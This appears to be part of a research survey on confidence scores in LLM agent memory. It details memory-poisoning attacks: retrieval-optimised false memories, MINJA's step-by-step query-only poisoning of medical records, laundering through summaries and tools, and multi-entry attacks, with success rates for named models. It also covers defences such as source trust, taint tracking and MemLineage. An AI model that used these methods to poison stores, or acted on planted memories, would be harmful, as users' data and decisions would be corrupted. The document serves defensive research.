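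The usual error is overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three methods of asking agents for their confidence all gave numbers above the agents' success rates. The paper proposes that this happens because an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it.

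*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) cites several studies of models' internal workings that also found stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy. But the direction that represents this signal in the model's internal state is almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A model's internal state may therefore contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence score it writes down.

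Papers disagree somewhat about whether stated confidence can at least rank answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition* concludes that it can, as long as the numbers are recalibrated before anyone treats them as probabilities. Zhechev and colleagues found the opposite for answers based on memory. In three of their five systems, stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. A second method, which uses the model's probability that its own answer is true, also scored 0.43. These results cover 1,368 answers, all from GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. A developer would need to test the ranking on the agent's own tasks before relying on it.

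Feedback can improve calibration. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*REHEARSE*, 2025) had models play a game that scored their confidence ratings, then summarised whether each model had been over- or underconfident. Giving the model that summary with new questions reduced average ECE by 58% across four models and three benchmarks, without retraining. Better calibration doesn't necessarily make the scores better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

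A model may also fail to act on its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with increasing penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence and calibration stayed about the same, and they could have used that confidence to decide when to decline to answer, but they didn't. An agent that sees a low score beside a memory may use the memory anyway, unless the program applies the threshold itself.

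### Confidence after retrieval

The text an agent retrieves from memory affects both its answer and its confidence. *NOVA* (2026) compares answers based only on a correct passage with answers based on that passage plus others. Adding a passage that contradicted the correct one made calibration much worse, but average confidence stayed about the same. The models tended to pick one side and state it with their usual confidence. An agent that retrieves both database entries is in the same situation, so high confidence in "MongoDB" would not rule out that the agent had also seen a conflicting entry.

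Adding unhelpful passages raised confidence, even when they were irrelevant to the question. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports less harm from irrelevant text. With ten passages, calibration was poor when none was helpful but very good when one was. Keeping that helpful passage and raising the number of unhelpful ones from nine to nineteen made no significant difference. The two findings are compatible if the first few irrelevant passages cause most of the harm. Both suggest that an agent's confidence is least dependable when the right memory is missing or something contradicts it, which is when a warning would be most useful.

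Some systems use a second language model to rate what they retrieve, but there is little evidence on how well calibrated these ratings are for agent memory. *ZenBrain* (2026) checks ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 1,986 questions about long conversations. At a target of 95%, the measured rate for the ZenBrain memory system was 95.8% with twenty retrieved candidates per question but 84.2% with five. Calibration measured with one number of candidates may therefore not hold with another. The ratings concern whether the system retrieved the right evidence, so they don't test whether a stored claim is true. The test also leaves out ZenBrain's own Bayesian confidence value.

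### Checking the stored number itself

Few studies compare a memory's recorded confidence with whether the memory is correct. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so using a simulator of phone tasks such as sending a message. An agent stored facts about contacts and settings, and the researchers then changed some of those facts without telling it. For 1,240 records of facts that an action depended on, the raw confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.319. The raw confidence was either the confidence recorded with the memory or a language model's own rating, whichever was higher when both existed. Taking the higher value favours overconfidence.

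Wang and colleagues then trained a model to predict errors from the confidence score and other information, such as the memory's age, its source and any conflicting entries. This reduced ECE to 0.082. They published reliability diagrams for both versions.

The Brier scores suggest that the improvement was mostly in calibration. The Brier score for the raw confidence was also 0.319, as it would be if almost every record had a confidence near 1 and about 32% of them were wrong. In that case, giving every record a score of 0.68 would produce a Brier score of 0.217, and the recalibrated scores did only slightly better, at 0.209. Recalibration would then have lowered the scores to a realistic average without making them much better at separating true records from false ones.

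Recalibrating the scores changed the agent's behaviour when Wang and colleagues used them in a gate that decided whether the agent should act, check a fact first, or decline. With raw confidence, the gate ordered no checks and let 99% of proposed actions through, and 66% of all cases ended in a harmful action. With recalibrated scores, it ordered checks and let 33% of actions through, including every safe action and no harmful ones. Much of the improvement came from the checks, and the recalibrated scores helped by triggering them. The researchers chose which facts to change, so the error rates don't estimate how often memories go wrong in real use.

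The system that Toma and colleagues tested also stores a confidence between 0 and 1, and adds 0.1 whenever a new observation supports a fact. They report an average error of 0.106 for this number, measured against confidence values that they had written into each history, such as 0.9 for a first report and 0.8 after an update. The error therefore shows how closely the system's scores match the researchers' expectations, but not whether facts scored 0.9 are true 90% of the time. The system correctly classified only 20% of changes as creating, supporting, updating or replacing a fact, and that classification determines how the confidence changes.

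A search of research preprints found no published calibration curve for the confidence field of a deployed memory product. The search did not cover vendors' own websites, where a company may have published one. Producing a curve takes a fair amount of work because someone has to check whether each sampled memory is true. If memories in one range of confidence scores are around 80% accurate, a vendor would need to check about 250 randomly chosen entries from that range alone to measure the accuracy to within five percentage points.

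## How a poisoned document passes a confidence threshold

When the errors in a memory store are accidental, even a weak confidence score is somewhat useful, because a threshold removes a larger share of the false entries than of the true ones. But an attacker can write a false entry designed to pass the threshold.

### The argument for a threshold

Suppose an agent uses only entries with a confidence of at least 0.7. The designer's reasoning depends on three premises:

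1. The score tracks truth, so entries above 0.7 are true more often than entries below it.
2. This holds for the kind of entry in question as well as for the entries on which somebody tested the score.
3. The writer of an entry can't raise its score without also making it more likely to be true.

Measures such as ECE and AUROC test the first premise on a sample of entries. The second premise is that the sample resembles what the agent will encounter in use. The third is easy to overlook because it matters only when someone is trying to get a false entry accepted.

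An attacker violates the third premise, and the second then fails too. If a developer finds that 95% of entries scoring above 0.9 are true, that figure applies to entries whose writers weren't trying to reach 0.9. Entries written to reach that score could all be false. The first premise can still hold for the store as a whole, so the developer's test doesn't reveal the attack.

The writer of a document can influence its confidence scores because most of the scores depend on the tone of the text, how closely it matches the question or how often it is repeated.

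### One document, three checks

In the running example, an attacker puts the MongoDB claim in a web page. The claim affects the backup script only if it enters the store, it ranks high enough for retrieval, and the model then relies on it.

A poisoned document must first pass the storage check. If that check scores tone, confident wording can be enough, as in Singh's phrasing test, where it earned a reliability score of 0.96. The lesson for designers, that "a signal the attacker can write cannot be the trust anchor", doesn't depend on the exact figure, which comes from claims Singh both wrote and scored.

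The retrieval cut-off comes next. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how an attacker can prepare for it without seeing the memory store. The attacker lists n questions that a user might plausibly ask, and a language model proposes different wordings of the false memory. Each wording m gets a score:

average similarity = (1/n) × Σ cos(m, qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th question. A second model rejects wordings that change the meaning, and the attacker keeps the highest-scoring wording that remains. Because the attacker selects the text for its retrieval score, a minimum retrieval score can't filter it out.

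The last check is the model's judgement. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a workflow rule. The model can then follow the planted memory and still appear to do what the user asked. For example, a planted note about which database to back up fits a request for a backup script.

The experimenters measured the three stages separately on models from 2026. They hid the planted text in realistic documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. An attacking model had repeatedly revised the text, using a second model's comments on why earlier attempts failed. The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where the model itself decided what to store. The retrieval and use figures are for later tasks on a related topic.

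| Model | Stored | Retrieved, once stored | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memory, but when the memory was already stored and the system retrieved it during a related task, the model acted on it 60% of the time. A model that rejects a document may still act on a memory made from it. On unrelated tasks, the system retrieved the planted memories only 13 to 18% of the time.

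With all three stages combined, 3 to 66% of attacks on agents' actions succeeded when the later task was related. For false preferences and beliefs, the range was 41 to 74%.

The same experiments show how a weak test can make a defence look strong. On GPT-5.5, a cruder attack that placed the false preference or belief in a made-up user review got it stored in 4% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for the optimised attack. When Kimi K2.6 was given carefully tuned instructions against storing such memories, it stored 6% of the optimised ones. That rose to 65% after the attacking model had a chance to adapt to the instructions. Adapting didn't help against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stored none before or after.

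Yang and colleagues also found that an attacker can make a text more likely to be stored. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol to refine planted instructions against agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which Mem0 stored the text rose from 61% to 77%. The refined texts also had strong effects on agents running on three other models. The two teams' results show what a threshold on a stored confidence score would have to catch, but neither team tested how much such a threshold would catch.

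### Three false statements against four true ones

Some systems combine several statements before comparing the result with a threshold. Under the Bayesian rule, four true statements, each with a reliability of 0.9, gave PostgreSQL odds of 6,561 to 1. A false statement with a reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds in favour of MongoDB by 0.96 / 0.04 = 24.

| False statements | Combined factor | Resulting odds | Probability of MongoDB |
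|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 273 to 1 for PostgreSQL | 0.4% |
| 2 | 576 | 11 to 1 for PostgreSQL | 8% |
| 3 | 13,824 | 2.1 to 1 for MongoDB | 68% |
| 4 | 331,776 | 51 to 1 for MongoDB | 98% |

Three false statements are enough to outweigh four true ones, because each false statement counts for 24 and each true one for 9. A fourth raises the confidence score for MongoDB well above a threshold of 0.7. The rule treats every statement as independent, so all four could come from one web page.

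This calculation assumes that the system knew both values from the start. Nous gives a new value a fixed starting probability no matter how well established the old value is, which is why two false statements were enough in the earlier example. In Singh's simulation, when wording determined reliability, a single false report overturned four trusted ones in all 400 trials. The simulation's settings must have favoured the attacker more than the numbers used here.

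### Ways into memory

Repetition can also help a false claim before any score exists. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- An agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- An agent has a standing policy, such as saving whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
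- An agent summarises its history into memory when its context fills up or a session ends.
- An agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Only the first channel requires the text to contain a command. In the other three, the model infers what to keep, so a false statement can enter memory because it looks worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in six classes, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Each cell of the table gives the share of attempts in which the agent stored the content, then the share of those stored entries that influenced the agent in a later session.

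| Attack class | How the content gets in | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells the agent to save it | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | A command takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Salience in summaries | Repetition makes a claim look important | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| Policy-conformant fact | A false claim looks like the information the agent should keep | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
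| False precedent | A made-up record describes a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Skill procedure | A harmful step becomes part of a reusable procedure | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

The paper counts an attack as successful once the agent has stored the content, so its average success rate of 50% can't be compared with rates that measure the agent's final action. Multiplying the two figures in a cell gives a better estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds. For a policy-conformant fact, which the MongoDB claim would be, the product is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES.

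Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for one. Other models might give different rates. In the email, Slack and web cases, the experimenters supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as external data instead of letting the agent fetch it.

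Detectors for prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, can stop some of these texts. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks in the first three classes, which leave recognisable patterns in the text, but only 43% of those in the last three. A false statement about a database, written in ordinary prose, contains few such patterns. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks brought its detection rates for the two groups close together, at 48% and 47%.

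### Poisoning through ordinary requests

An attacker may not need a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by someone who can only send requests like any other user. The attack works on agents that save each request with the reasoning they used to answer it, share those records among users, and retrieve similar ones as examples.

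Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation that links A's data to B.
2. The agent repeats the link in its own reasoning, answers with B's data and saves the record.
3. The attacker sends similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier records and keeps making the link, until the explanation is gone and the false reasoning remains.

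The final record pairs a harmless question with false reasoning that the agent wrote itself. A check of the question finds nothing wrong, and a system that trusts the agent's own conclusions more than outside text would give the record a high score.

Dong and colleagues ran the attack on three kinds of agent using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded. On average, 98.2% of attempts produced a poisoned record. The attack success rate averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57% for one set of health records to 99% for a shopping agent on GPT-4o.

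The shopping agent saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. This check doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker is the user and can approve the poisoned result. A stored confidence score initially based on user feedback would have the same weakness.

Filtering the records was also difficult because the embeddings of poisoned and legitimate records overlapped and similarity scores couldn't separate them. With instructions written for this attack on health records, GPT-4o flagged 261 of 270 attack requests to the health agents, but none of the 225 sent to the other agents. With more general instructions, it flagged 82 of those 225, but also 34 of 50 harmless requests for one of the health datasets.

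Legitimate records weakened the attack in some settings. As the number of unrelated, harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of health records fell from 69% to 31%, but it barely changed for the shopping agent.

### A trust threshold on health records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA against an agent that answers clinical questions by writing database code. One of their defences gives a trust score from 0 to 1 to every candidate memory, which consists of a question, the knowledge retrieved for it and the agent's code.

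A guard, which runs on the same model as the agent, sets a candidate memory's initial trust score. The score is based on whether the code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the agent's answer agrees with the reference answer. The software then adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the dataset's labels and checking for dangerous code and for known phrases that redirect one patient to another. It can also rerun the code in an isolated environment. The agent stores the candidate only if its score is high enough and no critical check fails.

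At retrieval, the agent lowers each entry's trust score according to its age, then leaves out entries that score below a cut-off or contain known redirection phrases. It ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the question.

This defence had an advantage because it used reference answers. A hospital's system wouldn't have them, since a hospital that already had the correct answer to every question wouldn't need the agent.

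Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a set of 101 attack requests, each combining a reasonable clinical question with an attempt to make the agent read one patient's data as another's. They ran the set once with GPT-4o mini as both agent and guard, and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored | 23 | 151 |
| Candidates rejected | 23 | 69 |
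| Scores of rejected candidates | 0 to 0.40, mean 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.40, mean 0.35 |
| Candidates stored | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of stored candidates | none | all 1.0 |
| Poisoned entries stored | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o mini, no entries got into memory, whether poisoned or harmless. The trust check blocked only two of the 101 attack requests. The guard had probably stopped many of the others earlier, so the run provides little evidence about whether the score can be used to identify poisoned entries.

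With Gemini, about two thirds of the stored entries were poisoned, and every one had a perfect confidence score. A simulated retrieval cut-off of 0.5 removed none of them.

In the Gemini run, the 54 poisoned entries and the 28 harmless ones all scored 1.0, so no threshold could separate them. Lowering the storage threshold could only add some of the 69 rejected candidates. Decay doesn't help either, since it lowers the scores of both kinds of entry alike.

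In the GPT-4o mini run, a threshold of 0.4 or less would let at least one candidate into memory. But both identified attack requests scored in the same low range as the other candidates, and the reported results don't show that harmless candidates scored higher. A threshold chosen for this run might also be wrong for another model. At 0.25, the agent running on Gemini would have stored all 69 candidates it rejected.

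Poisoned entries scored 1.0 even though the score included reference answers. This may be because the agent sometimes answered the clinical question correctly while the false redirection stayed in the text of the request. The answer and the code would then pass, but the stored entry could still mislead the agent later. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" instead of a "security filter".

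These are single runs on old models with a mostly hostile workload, so the rates don't predict how a current system would perform. The agent and guard also changed together, so it's impossible to tell which caused the difference. The tied scores are still a clear example of a threshold failing because the score doesn't separate good entries from bad ones.

### Correct memories that crowd out false ones

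In the same study, starting with correct entries in the memory worked much better as a defense, even without a trust score. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried 50 versions of the attack on one pair of patients. When the memory was empty, the attack success rate with GPT-4o mini was 62%. When it held six entries, two of them correct records about the targeted patient, the rate fell to 6.67%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

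This agent retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The correct records about the patient were often closer to the new question than the poisoned ones, so they filled most of the three retrieval slots. With more slots, the agent also retrieved poisoned records.

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
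|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The memory held six original entries and the agent received four attack requests, so retrieving ten records returned nearly the whole memory. The protection came from correct entries filling the limited places in the search results, and an attacker who can write a closer match to the question may get a false entry retrieved instead. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be harder in a hospital with millions of records. That is plausible for patients with long histories, but a new patient may have no correct entries to keep the false one out of the results.

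### Harm spread over several entries

A threshold applies to each entry separately, but some attacks depend on several entries together or on a later task. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested single false entries, false content divided among several entries, and entries that have no effect until a particular task comes up. It found that checking new entries for consistency before storing them works fairly well against the first kind but much less well against the other two.

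In the running example, an attacker could plant three notes in different documents. The first says that the company has two database servers, the second says that the newer one is faster, and the third gives the attacker's address as the newer server's address. Each note looks routine, but when the agent retrieves all three for a backup request, it may send the company's data to the attacker. The first two notes could even be true, in which case a perfectly accurate confidence score would let them through.

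Gao and colleagues measure such combinations by removing entries and comparing the agent's responses:

interaction = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the response after removing each entry alone, and Δ₁₂ is the change after removing both. A change counts as 1 if it restores the correct response and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction is Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂. When the attack needs both entries, removing either one restores the correct response, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When one entry causes all the harm, the interaction is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A confidence score stored with one entry can't represent this interaction, because the interaction depends on what else the agent retrieves.

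More capable models were also vulnerable. Without defences, planted memories led GPT-5 to the attacker's answer in 67% of the 1,227 cases and the older GPT-4o in 55%. With no planted memories, GPT-5 gave the right response in 97% of cases, so it could usually do the task.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on one question

A well-calibrated score can still be misleading for the entries that answer a particular question. Suppose a store contains 1,000 entries with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 of them are true, so the score is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then adds ten false entries about the production database, worded so that they also score 0.95. Now 950 of 1,010 entries are true, or 94.1%. The calibration error is less than one percentage point, even though all ten of the added entries about the production database are false.

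If the agent retrieves the top five entries for a question, an attacker who phrases the new entries to match that question can fill all five places, as planted texts often did in PoisonedRAG. For the colleague who asks which database production uses, the accuracy of the retrieved entries then falls to zero, while every other user sees the same results as before.

The two figures differ because calibration averages over all the entries in the store, while the attacker chooses which question the false entries answer. A threshold of 0.9 lets all ten through, and raising it above 0.95 would also remove the 950 true entries.

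A routine audit could easily miss the attack. A random sample of 100 entries would have about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten. If it did contain one, that entry would be among about five ordinary mistakes, and its score would not set it apart.

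## Trust based on where a memory came from

Source trust is a level that the memory system gives an entry when writing it, based only on the channel the text came through. The system relies on the channel because an attacker who writes a web page controls how sure the page sounds, how closely it matches a question and how often it repeats a claim, but usually can't make it reach the agent as a message from the company's own engineer.

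*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory system, Aegis, that bases trust on where a memory came from. Aegis has five trust levels, each with a numerical value: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system. Users' messages count as internal or privileged. Web pages, tool results and messages from other agents count as untrusted. A program can give an entry it writes a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one.

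A trust score based on a memory's source does not measure the probability that the memory is true. If an engineer misremembers which database the company uses and a hosting company's web page correctly announces a migration, the system will still trust the engineer's statement more. A system that trusts all users' messages would also have trusted the attacker in the attack that Dong and colleagues ran on shared memories, because that attacker was an ordinary user. The advantage of source trust is that a system can assign it without knowing which statements are true.

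### Wording can lower trust but not raise it

Singh uses source trust as a ceiling on the reliability of a statement:

r = min(source, content)

Here, source is the trust level of the channel, and content is the reliability that a model infers from the wording. The planted MongoDB claim had a content value of 0.96 but a source value of 0.2, so r is 0.2, the lower of the two, and the attacker can't raise it by rewording the claim. Doubtful wording can still lower r for a trusted channel. If engineers' messages had a source value of 0.9 and the remark "I think prod is still on Postgres, but check" had a content value of 0.25, r would be 0.25.

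To test the ceiling, Singh simulated an attack. Four trusted statements first established the true value. The attacker then added up to 50 statements of one false value through the channel with a level of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials of each combination.

| How the memory settles conflicts | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
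| Keeps the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian rule, reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian rule, reliability capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the planted statements the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the trust levels assigned to sources, not from the Bayesian rule.

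The rule protects against any number of statements only if the channel's level is at most 0.5. With two possible values, a claim at a level below 0.5 counts against the value it names, so 50 claims for MongoDB at 0.2 make MongoDB much less likely than one does. At 0.55, each claim multiplies the odds of MongoDB by only about 1.22, but the attacker can repeat it. If the true statements have put the odds at 6,561 to 1 for PostgreSQL, 44 such claims make MongoDB the more likely value. This fits Singh's finding that the defence fails above about 0.55.

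The Bayesian rule also suggests that an attacker could get around the defence by first planting claims that name other databases, because the neutral point falls as the number of known values grows. With eleven known values, a claim for MongoDB at 0.2 would multiply MongoDB's odds against PostgreSQL by 2.5. Singh's flood did not test this attack because it used only one false value. A designer could prevent it by making the lowest trust level mean "no effect" for any number of values.

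Treating low-trust claims as evidence against themselves also harms honest users. With two known values, the engineer's hedged remark about Postgres, at 0.25, would make PostgreSQL less likely. If a true correction arrives through a low-trust channel, the rule pushes the memory further from the truth. Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy fell to 21% in scenarios with many false statements, but only to 88% where conflicts were rare.

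Singh also tested the defence in a small coding assistant working on one repository. Singh planted a false report of a move to MongoDB through the web channel. It always misled an assistant that simply stored and retrieved statements, but never misled the one using Nous. When a true correction came through a low-trust channel, the simple assistant was always right and the one using Nous was always wrong.

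Singh set the trust levels by hand and used artificial data, so these results show what the rule does when the levels are right, but not how often a real system would set them correctly.

### When 1.2% of the memory is false

Unlike Nous, many systems keep conflicting statements as separate entries. In those systems, source trust can only influence which entries the agent retrieves. Karunanidhi measured how well this works in their own system, Aegis.

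In the test, Aegis stored each exchange in LongMemEval's chat histories as one memory. It retrieved 15 memories per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 used them to answer. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that stated it in words close to the question's. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. The 360 planted memories made up about 1.2% of the total. They contained no instructions and were not tuned to the retriever.

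| Memory | Weight of source trust | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved text | Planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not applicable | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned | none | 0.300 | 20% | 100% |
| Poisoned | 0.15 (Aegis default) | 0.317 | 20% | 87% |
| Poisoned | 0.35 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Without source trust, the planted memories reduced the system's accuracy by about two thirds. They filled a fifth of the 15 places, so on average all three reached the model for every question. The default setting made no measurable difference to accuracy.

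Before storing an entry, Aegis also screens its content for malformed input, passwords and other secrets, and phrases typical of prompt injection. It can use a language model to classify the text as well. This screening blocked none of the 360 planted memories.

The screen is fairly effective, and its best version caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. The paper's abstract pairs this figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless texts containing suspicious words, but that rate comes from a different version, which caught 62%. The version that caught 83% had a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

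Karunanidhi argues that no screen limited to the text could do much better, because a false number of playlists looks exactly like a true one. A screen that also searched the existing memories could have found the conflict here, since the true answers were already in the store, but it would still have needed a basis for choosing between the two numbers.

### Why the default weight failed

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum. Leaving out smaller terms for age, past usefulness and other details of origin, the score is:

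score = w_s × similarity + w_t × source trust

The default weights are w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15. An internal memory has a source trust of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0, so the internal memory gains 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. The untrusted memory can make up for this by matching the question more closely. It ranks higher if its similarity exceeds the internal memory's by more than:

(w_t × 0.7) / w_s = 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175

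The planted memories scored 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence, so the default weight was too small to offset the gap. This gap can't have held for every question, because some other memory ranked first in 13% of them.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raises the margin to 0.245 / 0.45, or 0.544. The table applies both settings to three invented entries. The planted entry again has an advantage of 0.32 over the true one.

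| Entry | Similarity | Score, default weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True database entry from an engineer | 0.60 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
| Planted entry from a web page | 0.92 | 0.552 | 0.414 |
| Loosely related note from an engineer | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the new weights, the true entry ranks above the planted one, but so does a note that hardly matches the question. If the web page had been the only source of the right answer, enough loosely related notes would have pushed that page out of the results.

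### When the needed evidence is untrusted

In the first experiment, every untrusted memory was false, so the trust level revealed which memories to avoid. Karunanidhi built two more collections to test what happens when the trust level doesn't reveal this, and recorded the expected results before running the tests.

The first collection kept the planted memories and also marked about a fifth of the harmless ones as untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. The larger weight still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. But none of the harmless memories marked untrusted contained an answer, so hiding them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.7000 as an upper bound on the benefit.

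The other collection had no planted memories, and the memories containing the answers were the untrusted ones. Without source trust, accuracy was 0.8583. With the larger weight on source trust, it fell to 0.0417, and the system didn't retrieve the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is safer than giving a false answer.

Few real stores would have all their evidence in untrusted entries. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional to the share of evidence in those entries, so an agent with 10% of its evidence there would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. This could happen without an attacker, for instance if an overcautious developer marked a company's support tickets as untrusted.

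Karunanidhi concludes from these results that no weight works, because one large enough to stop an attacker also excludes useful text. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments tried only two settings. Weights of 0.53 and 0.25 would give a margin of 0.33, just above the poison's advantage. Even the larger weight didn't exclude untrusted text completely in the first experiment, where planted memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text. The argument against a middle setting is still plausible, since an attacker who can adjust the wording could probably gain more than 0.32. The results also come from only one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model.

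### Reserving places by source

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the weight with a limit on how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources. For example, 12 of 15 places might go to trusted entries and three to untrusted ones. Untrusted entries could then never fill more than three places, however closely they matched, and a useful web page could still get one of them. Nobody had built or tested this in Aegis when the paper appeared.

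The first experiment suggests that the limit would be hard to choose. The planted memories took only three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. A limit of one would have let through only one planted memory per question, next to the genuine evidence. But that memory would probably have taken the only place available to honest untrusted evidence, because the planted memories matched the question so well. A limit reduces how much untrusted text the model reads, but the model must still judge which memories to rely on.

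### Laundering

All these rules depend on the trust level staying with the content. Laundering breaks that link by passing the content through something the system trusts. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways it can happen. In the running example, they would work like this:

- **Summaries.** The agent reads the planted page and saves a note in its own words that production uses MongoDB. The system records the agent as the author.
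- **Trusted tools.** The company's internal search tool returns text from the planted page, and the system gives the text the tool's trust level.
- **False agreement.** The attacker plants the claim on several pages, and the system counts them as independent confirmation.

Consolidation routinely produces such summaries, so laundering doesn't require a sophisticated attacker. When Singh sent the false statements through a trusted tool and let them take on the tool's trust level, the attack success rate returned to 100%, even with the ceiling in place. It fell to 0% again when the statements kept the low trust level of their original source.

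Keeping that level is called taint tracking. The system marks untrusted text as tainted and passes the mark on to everything made from it, including summaries, tool results and later memories. Singh considers taint tracking a requirement of the defence but didn't build it. It is hard to decide what counts as "made from" untrusted text. If an agent reads ten documents and writes one note, a strict system taints the note whenever any of the ten is untrusted. After a few weeks of browsing, much of the memory might be tainted. A more selective system has to determine which documents influenced the note, and it can make mistakes.

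### MemLineage and the history of an entry

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records where each memory came from. Every entry has a digital signature, a code that identifies its writer and reveals any later change. The system also keeps a log from which nobody can delete an entry without being detected. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on agent records in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering.

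A signature doesn't prevent laundering, because the agent really did write and sign the summary. MemLineage therefore also stores a graph that links each new entry to the entries the agent had in its context when writing it, known as its parents. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. The level of a new entry c is:

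level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents p with weight(p, c) > τ

τ is a threshold that decides which links count. Ouyang and Hou prove that if an untrusted entry leads to a later entry through a chain in which every link is above τ, the later entry is also untrusted. The proof goes one link at a time: each entry in the chain has an untrusted parent that counts, so it becomes untrusted too.

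The guarantee fails if even one link's weight is at or below the threshold. In one test, the weights shrink by 30% with every rewrite, from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the untrusted level survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. A higher threshold makes this system less safe because it discards more evidence of an untrusted origin. The weights were scripted, so they don't show how quickly a real model's estimates would shrink.

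MemLineage labels an entry as trusted when no link passes the threshold, so an attacker who can hide the links gets full trust. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this weakness and suggest that operators can choose the opposite default. A simpler method gives every parent a weight of 1, so the level never fades, but it also taints notes that only shared a context with untrusted text.

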